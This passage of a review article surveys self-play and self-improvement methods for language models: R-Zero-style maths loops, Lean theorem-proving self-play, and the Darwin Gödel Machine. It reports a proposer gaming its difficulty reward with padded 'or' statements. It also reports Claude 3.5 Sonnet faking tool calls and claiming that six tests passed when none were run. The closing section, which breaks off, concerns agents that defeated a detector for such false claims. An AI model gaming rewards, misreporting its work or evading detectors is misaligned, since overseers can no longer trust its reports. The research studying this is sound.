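| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
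| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Every model improved, although some of the paper's other averages for the same models differ by up to a point. Training the proposer accounted for about two-thirds of the 4B Qwen model's gain and a third of the 8B model's. The 4B model's average also came close to the 50.6 achieved by a version trained on a set of human-labelled mathematics problems.

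The gain on general reasoning is less certain. For the 4B model, it is 7.5 points in the paper's abstract but 4.8 points in the table of general benchmarks, where the score rises from 26.3 to 31.2. The untrained model's score on one of those benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, is 50.6 in that table and 37.4 in another.

### The decline

When Huang and colleagues ran the loop for longer on Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all three eventually got worse. The smallest peaked after the first iteration and the largest after the third. When a single 4B model played both roles, as in Absolute Zero, it began to decline after one iteration. "Labels" in the table means the share of the voted answers that an outside model, Gemini, judged correct.

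| Iteration | Two models: score | Two models: labels | One model: score | One model: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero for five iterations. The 4B model's average score fell from 49.1 after the third iteration to 42.9 after the fifth, so it lost almost all of its earlier gain. The 8B model's fell only from 54.7 to 53.1 and stayed well above its starting score of 49.2.

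Both sets of runs suggest that larger models keep their early gains longer, but another team's results don't fit this pattern. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, also ran five iterations, using six mathematics tests and a slightly different reward for the solver. Their 4B model finished 8.2 points above its starting score, and their 8B model only 0.5 points above. The loss of early gains is therefore well supported, but how it depends on model size is less clear.

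### Worsening answers

The most obvious possible cause of the decline is errors in the solver's answer key. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini to check the labels for the 4B model. By GPT-4o's assessment, 79% of the labels were correct in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Gemini's assessment of a different sample produced the lower figures in the table above. The true accuracy is therefore uncertain, but it fell steeply by both measures.

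The labels got worse partly because the questions got harder. The solver from the first iteration answered 59% of that iteration's questions correctly but only 47% of the third iteration's. The filter also selects questions with doubtful labels, because it discards any question on which eight or more answers agree, where the majority vote is most likely to be right. Shafayat and colleagues had kept majority-vote training from collapsing by doing nearly the opposite, choosing the questions on which the model's attempts agreed most. Still, the 4B model's mathematics average was 1.7 points lower without R-Zero's filter, which also removes questions on which hardly any answers agree, many of them ambiguous.

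Some ambiguous questions pass the filter. In one question from Dineen and colleagues' runs, a farmer plants rows of three apple trees, 5 metres apart, in a field 30 metres long and 20 metres wide. The number of trees could be 12, 15, 18 or 21, depending on which way the rows run and whether there is a row on each edge. A solver's answers would probably vary, and R-Zero's reward cannot distinguish that from disagreement about a hard problem. But wrong answers seem to be a bigger problem than ambiguity. Of 510 questions that passed the filter in the last iteration of an 8B run, GPT-4.1-mini judged 465 to be well posed but agreed with the answer in only 163 cases. In these runs, the answers came from the proposer, not from a vote.

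Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause of the decline. The 0.6B model began to get worse after an iteration in which 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving when only 48.8% of its labels were. So no single level of accuracy triggers the decline across models, but bad labels could still be the main cause, because a larger model may tolerate more errors. The kind of error could also matter more than the number, as Wilson and colleagues found when they compared random mistakes with mistakes that all pushed the model in the same direction.

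In a better test, Dineen and colleagues took the questions that an 8B proposer wrote in its fifth iteration, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini reached independently, and trained a fresh 4B model on them. The model's average score over seven mathematics tests rose from 30.1 to 38.2. Late questions can therefore still be useful once those with wrong answers are removed, although a fresh model has more to learn from them than a solver that has already been through five iterations.

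Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the majority vote with programs in a similar loop for models that answer questions about images. The model converts each image into a structured record, such as a table of a chart's values, and fixed programs use the record to write questions and compute the answers. Human raters found 94% of these answers correct, compared with 76% for majority voting. Over three rounds, a 2B model's average gain on ten image benchmarks grew from 3.2 to 3.8 points. This growth is encouraging, but R-Zero's 4B model also improved for three rounds before it declined. The method also needs a supply of images and question templates written by hand.

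### Different wording, same skill

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. Suppose one question describes a farmer's chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 28 legs, and another describes 10 vehicles, all motorcycles or cars, with 28 wheels. The questions share few words, but both give the equations x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28. The proposer can avoid the penalty by changing the story or by reusing a question from an earlier iteration.

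Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar earlier ones. Under R-Zero, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%, even though the repetition penalty fell. Counts of varied wording can also mislead. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions nearly halved in 50 training steps and then recovered. But the questions had become much longer by then, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs even when the mathematics is no more varied.

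R-Diverse changes what counts as a repeat. A separate coding model translates each question into a short program that would solve it, with neutral names in place of chickens or cars. Another model turns the program into a list of numbers, so that the system can calculate how similar two programs are. It stores these lists for every question that passed the filter in earlier iterations, and subtracts a second penalty from the proposer's reward:

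penalty = ½ × (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25)

A negative bracket counts as 0. A question with a similarity of 0.8 to its closest predecessor and 0.35 to the whole store would lose ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.2. The first bracket discourages copying one old question, and the second discourages questions that resemble the store as a whole. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set, to keep the solver from forgetting.

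| Model | Untrained | R-Zero, 3 iterations | R-Zero, 5 iterations | R-Diverse, 3 iterations | R-Diverse, 5 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

These are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. A wider average that includes three general reasoning benchmarks also kept rising through the fifth iteration. Scores on some individual tests did not keep rising. The 8B model's score on the 2025 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, fell from 17.7 after three iterations to 12.2 after five, below its starting score of 16.7.

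This is the strongest evidence that repetition contributes to the decline, because R-Diverse still trains on majority votes, and wrong labels alone did not force the average down within five iterations. The two causes may be connected, though, since more varied questions could also have had more accurate labels. R-Diverse also relies on two outside models to compare questions, so the loop is no longer entirely self-contained.

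### An early narrowing of the proposer

Dineen and colleagues found that most of the loss of variety happened between the first and second iterations, before the solver's scores began to fall in Huang and colleagues' runs. The proposer is prompted to write problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, but by the fifth iteration, one 8B proposer was generating questions such as how many batches it takes to bake 60 cookies on 5 trays that hold 12 each. Only 6.4% of its questions fell within the filter's difficulty range.

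Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, restricts the words the proposer can use. A language model writes by choosing from a fixed list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each batch, the system bars the proposer from using a random 15% or 25% of them, apart from those it needs to format a question. The barred set changes every time, so the proposer can't rely on one template. Simply making the proposer's choices more random failed because the proposer then produced too few valid questions.

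| Model | Untrained | No dropout | 15% barred | 25% barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The scores are averages over six mathematics tests after five iterations, with three runs for each setting. The largest gain over the version without dropout was 4.4 points, for the 8B model, but about 3.7 of those points came from three contests with only 30 or 40 problems each. On the larger MATH500, the model's score fell from 69.9 to 68.1. For the 4B model, the milder version of dropout raised the average by one point, while the stronger version lowered it.

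Dropout also made the answers worse. In the fifth iteration, 32% of the 8B proposer's answers were correct, compared with 38% without it. To isolate the value of the questions, the researchers repeated their test with a fresh 4B model and answers confirmed by GPT-5-mini. Questions written with dropout brought the model to 41.3, compared with 38.2 for those written without it. Variety therefore seems to help even when the answers are reliable. Using a more capable proposer helped little. Pairing an 8B proposer with a 4B solver gave 38.8, about the same as pairing two 4B models.

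### Whether each round adds anything to learn

A more general explanation is Liu and colleagues' earlier argument that self-play stalls when it stops adding learnable information. Repeated questions can cause this, but so could questions that are all different and still too easy, or too random, to teach the model anything.

The researchers measure learnable information with a quantity called epiplexity. They train a model on a set of questions and compare how surprising each token was before the model had seen it with how surprising it is after training. Surprise is log₂(1/probability), in bits. If the model gave a token a probability of 1/8 at first and 1/2 after training, its surprise fell from 3 bits to 1, so the token adds 2 bits. A token adds nothing if the model could already predict it, or if it is random and the model never learns to predict it.

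Liu and colleagues tracked this measure over nine iterations of Absolute Zero's coding tasks with a 3B model. On tasks that ask for an input, the solver's average reward climbed from 0.15 to 0.94. The learnable information was about 49,000 bits in the first iteration, reached 183,000 in the eighth and fell back to 49,000 in the ninth, so a rising reward did not mean that the tasks offered more to learn.

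The swings are harder to interpret. On all three kinds of task, the measure jumped between a low level and a high one, with little in between. This may be partly due to the calculation, which uses the value from whichever pass through the data gives the best overall fit. A small change in the data could therefore change which pass is used. The measure also depends on the model that does the learning, and a set of questions can contain many learnable patterns that have no use in mathematics.

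The experiment did not involve R-Zero, but Dineen and colleagues applied the same measure to it. Without dropout, the measure stabilized after the second iteration, as did their other signs of narrowing. With dropout, it was about 35% higher. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show whether a lack of learnable information makes a solver worse or only stops it from improving.

### Adding human examples

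If a closed loop runs short of new material, supplying some from outside should help. R-Few, a system by Yu and colleagues, adds a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The proposer is given up to five of these examples before it writes a question, and the solver trains on them alongside the proposer's questions.

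| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All of WebInstruct, no self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

These averages cover five mathematics and four general reasoning benchmarks. Training lasted ten rounds, each with 10 solver steps, compared with 15 in R-Zero. The variety and length of R-Few's questions stayed stable throughout, and Yu and colleagues say only that the human examples delay the plateau. With 5% of the data, the 8B model slightly outscored one trained on the whole collection, while the 4B model remained well behind.

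Part of the gain may come from ordinary supervised learning, since the solver practises directly on the human examples. But the loop also contributed, because the 8B model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 when the researchers did not train the proposer. Developers can also partly control what the model learns by choosing the examples. Examples from one subject tended to help most in that subject, and mathematics examples had the broadest benefits.

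Documents are another source of new material. SPICE, a loop that writes questions and takes their answers from a large collection of texts, scored 51.4 with the 4B model and 55.4 with the 8B model in the same comparison. Its figures come from a separate report, so small differences from R-Few mean little, but both loops scored higher than R-Zero.

### Images and open-ended tasks

Similar loops for models that read images usually need some pictures to start with. *MM-Zero* (2026) avoids this by adding a third role, the coder. The proposer invents a visual concept and questions about it, the coder writes a program that draws the picture, and the solver uses the picture to answer the questions. The method improved scores on a wide range of image benchmarks. Running the program guarantees a picture to ask about, but this is a weaker check than in Heakl and colleagues' system, where a program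 also computes the answer.

Creative writing and conversation are harder to include in such a loop because a majority vote can't grade them. Huang and colleagues let the proposer write questions on any subject, not only mathematics, though the questions still had short answers that the solver could vote on. The 8B model's general reasoning scores rose by less than a point on each of three tests, and the 4B model's hardly changed.

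*G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that develops alongside the proposer and the solver. A judge that changes between rounds may become more lenient, as with self-rewarding models. R-Zero's decline was easy to detect because mathematics benchmarks have answer keys. Detecting a similar decline in essays would require people, or a model outside the loop, to compare essays from different rounds without knowing which round each came from.

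## Self-play in theorem proving: problems that a proof checker can grade

R-Zero's answer key became less accurate as its questions got harder. Self-play loops in formal mathematics avoid this problem because a computer can check a proof with certainty, however hard it was to find. Their progress has still levelled off, partly because a proposer can write theorems whose proofs are valid but teach the solver nothing useful, and a proof checker cannot detect this.

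### What Lean checks and what it leaves open

Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. People and AI systems usually build a Lean proof out of tactics, small programs that each carry out a step such as splitting a goal in two. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain that the tactics produce a complete record of the argument, which a part of Lean called the kernel then checks. A few loopholes remain, such as writing "sorry" in place of a missing step or assuming an extra axiom. Hubert and colleagues therefore run a final check that each proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

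An accepted proof establishes the theorem exactly as written, which may not be what its author meant. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) examined 20 unproved statements from LeanWorkbook, a collection of problems translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. They judged 16 of the translations accurate but only 7 of the statements provable. Some of the other 13 statements lacked a necessary assumption.

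Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem was worth proving. It accepts a proof that 7,432 + 1 = 7,433 just as it accepts a proof of a deep result. In their survey of recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues treat choosing what is worth evaluating as a separate problem, which a more reliable judge does not solve.

### Two earlier provers

A prover that trains only on a fixed set of problems eventually runs out of proofs to learn from. In Dong and Ma's experiments, a model that had proved about 11% of LeanWorkbook made 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements, and only 131 were correct.

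Their system, STP, adds a proposer that takes a theorem the model has already proved and writes a related conjecture. The solver attempts each conjecture 32 times, and the proposer trains on the conjectures that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. For example, the proposer started from the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1, and wrote the conjecture that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every positive whole number n.

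STP proved 28.5% of the problems in LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system. On miniF2F, a held-out test of high-school competition problems, it proved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem, compared with 54.9% for a model that DeepSeek had trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

Dong and Ma had to discourage needlessly complicated conjectures. They discarded the 20% of candidates whose proofs were shortest relative to the length of the conjecture, and favoured conjectures that resembled the unproved statements. Some odd ones still got through, such as the conjecture that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the remainder is always 0.

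AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, uses self-written problems only when it can't solve a target problem. Its main training used about 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had translated from about a million existing problems. For a hard target, a Gemini model with fixed weights writes hundreds of thousands of variants, including simplifications, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the target together until it proves the target. It solved three problems this way at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, each in two to three days. One was the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved.

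AlphaProof solved 43.7% of 258 past olympiad problems with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 58.3% after training on variants of each problem. The training used an average of 500 chip-days per problem, 1,000 times as much computing as the search. Hubert and colleagues did not report results for a search with that much computing, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the variants and how much from the extra computing.

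### Self-Guided Self-Play

*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) anticipated that a prover could stall on hard targets. In its hypothetical example, a prover practises on 100 known theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The prover would learn to prove the 100 theorems and then stop improving, because the gap in difficulty between them and Goldbach's conjecture is too large. To continue, it would need other conjectures that help with Goldbach's but are not too hard for its current ability.

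In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) built Self-Guided Self-Play, a loop designed to produce such conjectures. It starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to write Lean proofs. One copy is the solver, one is the proposer and one is the guide, which scores the proposer's problems.

The loop had 3,323 target problems, ranging from school mathematics to undergraduate level. The researchers used two existing provers to remove easy problems and problems whose negation was provable. They then drew a random sample and removed the problems that GPT-5 mini judged impossible. Each round has four steps.

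1. Propose. For every target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes one simpler problem that should help with it.
2. Attempt. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. Rate. The guide compares each new problem with its target and gives it a score.
4. Update. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solved in no more than half of its attempts. The proposer trains on its reward, and the guide stays fixed.

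The proposer's reward is a product:

reward = difficulty × guide score

Difficulty is a learnability reward much like Absolute Zero's. If s is the share of the eight attempts that succeed, difficulty is 1 − s, except that it is 0 when every attempt fails or when s is among the highest 30% in that round. The guide score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem includes assumptions that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole guide score is 0.

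Suppose the solver proves a new problem in two of eight attempts, so its difficulty is 0.75. The guide gives it 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, and finds no redundant assumptions. The guide score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 out of a possible 7. If the same problem ended in a string of unrelated alternatives, its complexity would be at least 3 and its reward would be 0. The formula is more lenient about relevance. A problem unrelated to the target gets 1 for relevance unless it is also trivial to prove, so a neatly stated one still has a guide score of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 out of 8.

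### Comparison with ordinary training and a larger model

As a baseline, the researchers trained the same solver on the targets alone. They tried three reinforcement learning algorithms, tuned the learning rate of each and kept the best. They then estimated the level at which this baseline would stop improving. Self-Guided Self-Play passed that level in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated limit was 7% higher. It also overtook STP after about a million generated outputs.

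The baseline failed to prove 1,346 of the targets in a run of 4 million outputs, while Self-Guided Self-Play proved nearly 10% of these in 8 million. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose these targets because the baseline had failed on them, and Self-Guided Self-Play had twice as many outputs. A second run of the baseline would probably prove a few of them too.

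After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did with four attempts at each (pass@4). The smaller model had made 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. The result shows that long practice on particular problems can make up for a large difference in size on those problems, but it doesn't show that the smaller model had become the better prover in general.

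In the rounds before the solver first proved a target, it trained on a growing share of the problems written for that target. We would expect this if the problems were useful stepping stones. It could also happen if the solver was getting better at everything, because it would then prove more of both the new problems and the targets at about the same time.

### What happened when parts were missing

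Bailey and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed.

| Version | The new problems | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Stayed close to the targets in length and form | Most; estimated limit 67.1% |
| No guide | Became long and full of alternatives | Fewer throughout; estimated limit 65.5% |
| Untrained proposer, no guide | Soon became too easy for the solver | Fewer still, but more than the baseline |
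| Proposer not shown the targets, no guide | Difficult but unhelpful | No more than the baseline |

Without the guide, the share of new problems with "or" statements as conclusions rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. The solver had more problems to train on than in the full system but proved fewer targets.

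The difficulty reward probably encourages such statements because proving "A or B" requires proving only one of the two. Suppose the proposer writes that, for every whole number n, either n² is even, or n + 1 is prime, or n² + n is even. The last part is always true and easy to prove, but an attempt that starts on another part may fail. The solver's success rate can therefore be low enough to earn the proposer a high reward, even though the problem contains almost no mathematics. This exploit works even though Lean grades every attempt correctly.

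The guide did prevent it, but with human help. Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a long trial, looked for flaws in the proposer's problems and told the guide to score problems with those flaws lower. The final instructions list chains of unrelated alternatives as a fault, so it is not surprising that the problems stayed short and mostly free of "or". A different kind of useless problem might still have got past the guide. The number of targets proved is better evidence that the guide helped. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest targets to require a guide that also learns, for example from which problems led quickly to a proof of their target.

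Showing the proposer the targets seems to have mattered more than the guide. The version without a guide still did much better than the baseline, but the version without the guide or the targets did not. Freezing the proposer also prevented it from exploiting its reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the proposer could write. As usable problems ran out, training became much like the baseline. AlphaProof's variant writer is also fixed, but it produces far more problems for each target.

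The solver can also cause the loop to fail. When the researchers trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that compares attempts at the same problem, its proofs quickly lost variety, and it tended to solve a problem in all eight attempts or in none. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had almost nothing to learn from, and the estimated limit was essentially the same as for CISPO without any new problems. The main experiment used an algorithm that only makes correct proofs of hard problems more probable. With that algorithm, the variety of proofs stayed stable and the proposer kept learning.

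### Estimating where progress will stop

The main measure in these experiments is the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once since training began. To estimate where it will level off, Bailey and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the number of outputs generated so far, used as a proxy for compute, and R(C) is the solve rate at that point. R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the asymptote, the rate that the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the value of C at which the solver has made half of its total gain. A larger B makes the curve approach A sooner.

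Suppose R₀ is 40%, A is 70%, C_mid is 2 million and B is 1. After 2 million outputs, the rate is 40 + 30 / (1 + 1) = 55%. After 8 million it is 40 + 30 / (1 + 0.25) = 64%, and after 18 million it is 67%. Each further point takes more outputs than the one before, and the rate never exceeds 70%, however much computing is used.

The asymptote can be used to compare methods that are still improving, but it is an extrapolation. The first curve in the table is the one just described. The second also starts at 40%, but has an asymptote of 75%, a C_mid of 2.87 million and a B of 0.8.

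| Outputs | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| 2 million | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 4 million | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| 8 million | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| Asymptote | 70% | 75% |

The curves differ by at most about half a point between 1 and 8 million outputs, but their limits are five points apart. A small departure from the assumed shape could therefore change the estimate considerably.

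Bailey and colleagues checked how stable their estimates were. Leaving out the last 30% of the data from the main run lowered the asymptote by 1.6%. When they fitted the curve to 100 random halves of the data, the asymptotes had a standard deviation of 1.1%, so they advise caution about smaller differences. The 1.6-point gap between the versions with and without the guide is only a little larger than that standard deviation, which doesn't include variation between runs because the random halves all came from one run. The full system was ahead at every point in training, which is stronger evidence that the guide helped.

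A cumulative solve rate can't fall, because a target still counts as solved if the solver can no longer prove it. The researchers therefore also tracked the share of targets proved within a single round's eight attempts. That share rose steadily, with no sign of the collapse seen in R-Zero.

The larger limitation is that the targets were also training problems. The solver was given no proofs of them, so it had to discover each proof itself, and the measure is the right one for someone who wants those particular theorems proved. But unlike the held-out tests of STP and AlphaProof, it doesn't show whether the solver became better at other theorems. The asymptote of 67.1% also doesn't mean that the remaining third of the targets are too hard for the method, since GPT-5 mini may have missed some unprovable ones.

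### More theorems or more mathematics

A self-play loop can also prove more and more theorems without getting closer to a target. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) represents theorems as points in a network and links two theorems if every prover of a given type has nearly the same chance of proving either one. The proposer starts from theorems the solver can prove and moves at random to linked ones, and the solver trains on the results.

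They proved that the number of theorems the solver can prove then grows exponentially with the number of rounds, provided the network is well enough connected. Roughly, for any finite group of theorems, at least a fixed share of the group's links must lead outside it. The result also depends on assumptions about how well a solver generalises from its training problems.

A solver could plateau even while the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially, because the new theorems could all be longer and longer sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within τ links of one that the solver can prove, where τ is a small whole number. Suppose two solvers can each prove six theorems. The first solver's six are closely related and have four other theorems within one link, while the second solver's six come from two separate areas and have 12. With τ = 1, the first solver scores 10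 and the second 18. Chen and Li propose a way of choosing conjectures that favours this spread. It needs a good estimate of which theorems are close to each other but, unlike the guide in Self-Guided Self-Play, doesn't need a list of flaws to avoid.

Some recent work drops the fixed target. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model generates conjectures and proves them in Lean. The loop rediscovered a research-level theorem. Rediscovering such a theorem is a more demanding test than proving many small variants, but it relies on mathematicians having already recognised the theorem as important. Hubert and colleagues consider it an open problem to give AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting.

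The solver in Self-Guided Self-Play writes a whole proof in one go. The strongest Lean provers now work instead as agents, with elaborate strategies for using extra computing on each problem. Bailey and colleagues see no reason why their loop could not train such an agent, but they have not tried it.

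## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that rewrite their own code

*Goedel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a theoretical system that uses proofs to decide how to change itself. A Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with a formal description of its own code and its goal. It searches for a proof that a change to its code would raise its expected reward, and makes the change only if it finds one. The search procedure is part of the code, so the machine can rewrite that too.

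Schmidhuber proved that such rewrites are globally optimal, within Gödel's limits on what a formal system can prove. A Gödel machine will never make a useful change that has no proof. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, treats the Gödel machine as the theoretical ceiling for self-improvement.

Nobody has found a way to prove that most practical changes would help. Whether a tool for running tests helps a coding agent, for example, depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with an experiment. An agent edits its own code, and a set of programming tasks shows how well the edited version works.

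### How the loop works

The first agent is a short Python program that lets a language model work on a software project. It has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. An archive starts with only this agent, and each iteration has five steps.

1. Choose a parent. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few children.
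2. Diagnose a failure. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, including the benchmark's own tests. It proposes one general improvement, worded as a feature request.
3. Edit. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Test. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and goes on to 50 more if it does well enough.
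5. Store. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is its number of working children, its weight in the first step is

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The chance of selection is the agent's weight divided by the total for the archive. Suppose the archive holds three agents.

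| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 11% |

A is the best coding agent, but the system is most likely to choose B as a parent because it has not yet tried to build on B, and even C could be chosen.

The loop changes only the harness around the language model. The model's weights, the benchmark, o1's instructions and the rules for choosing and storing agents all stay fixed. Ren and colleagues note that changes to the harness are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights.

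### Gains on two benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix reported problems in real Python projects, often by changing several files. Polyglot has smaller exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Java. The agents attempted the SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Polyglot exercises with o3-mini.

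| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

A human programmer might have made many of the same changes. The SWE-bench agent gained the ability to view a range of lines and to replace a single passage instead of a whole file. It also retried up to three times if its fix was empty or changed only test files. Later versions wrote several fixes and had a model choose among them.

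The tests were small because the SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Most agents were tested on no more than 60 tasks, and only the strongest went on to a total of 200. Those 200 tasks come from three software projects, and about three-quarters concern one of them, the web framework Django. The best agent was selected and scored on the same tasks, which favours lucky agents. On Polyglot, the best agent's score fell from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent's hardly changed. The improvement was still large and repeatable, with three Polyglot runs averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

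Another risk was that o1, which could see the benchmark's tests, would pass on solutions to particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. They also tested the best agents with other language models and on the other benchmark, where memorised solutions would be of little use.

| Agent developed on | What changed in the test | First agent | Best agent |
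|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent's improvements carried over well, but the Polyglot agent's hardly did. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even the unmodified first agent scored 32.0% on Polyglot, more than the best agent scored with o3-mini after 80 iterations. Some of the changes the loop found on Polyglot may therefore have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that a different model did not have.

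OpenHands, an open-source agent built by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine thus roughly matched the best open-source design of early 2025, though commercial agents still scored higher.

### Whether better agents became better improvers

Editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming might also get better at improving itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made every edit, whichever parent the system had chosen, so the agents could improve at their tasks but not at making the next change. Another version had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, and a third always built on the best one.

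| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Frozen improver | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |

The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points with the full system and by 19 with a frozen improver, so most of the gain did not require a better improver. The other 11 points suggest that the agents did become better at editing themselves. So does the share of new agents that still worked, which was 41 out of 80 with the full system and 26 out of 80 with the frozen improver.

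This is modest evidence of recursive improvement. The ten-point difference on Polyglot amounts to five tasks. The two systems' archives also soon held different agents, whereas in a swap test both systems would improve the same ones. The frozen improver could change a file only by rewriting all of it, and much of its disadvantage may come from that editing tool, which the full system had to replace only once. A single gain like this would make later edits more reliable without making them progressively better.

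The archive made a larger difference. Without it, one bad edit handicapped every later agent, and the Polyglot score did not rise. Always building on the best agent worked better but fell well short of the full system. As with POET's walkers, the route to the best result included apparent setbacks. The final SWE-bench agent descended from two agents, created at iterations 4 and 56, that had scored below their parents.

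### Agents that defeated a detector

Zhang and colleagues also used the loop for a different goal, to produce agents that would prevent false claims about tool use. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a very long record of earlier work, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

Their detector relied on special markers that the agent's code added to the record of every real tool call. A model that imitated a tool call would tend to copy the markers into its own text, where the detector could find them. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding false claims. If it made none, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools whenever it called the model.

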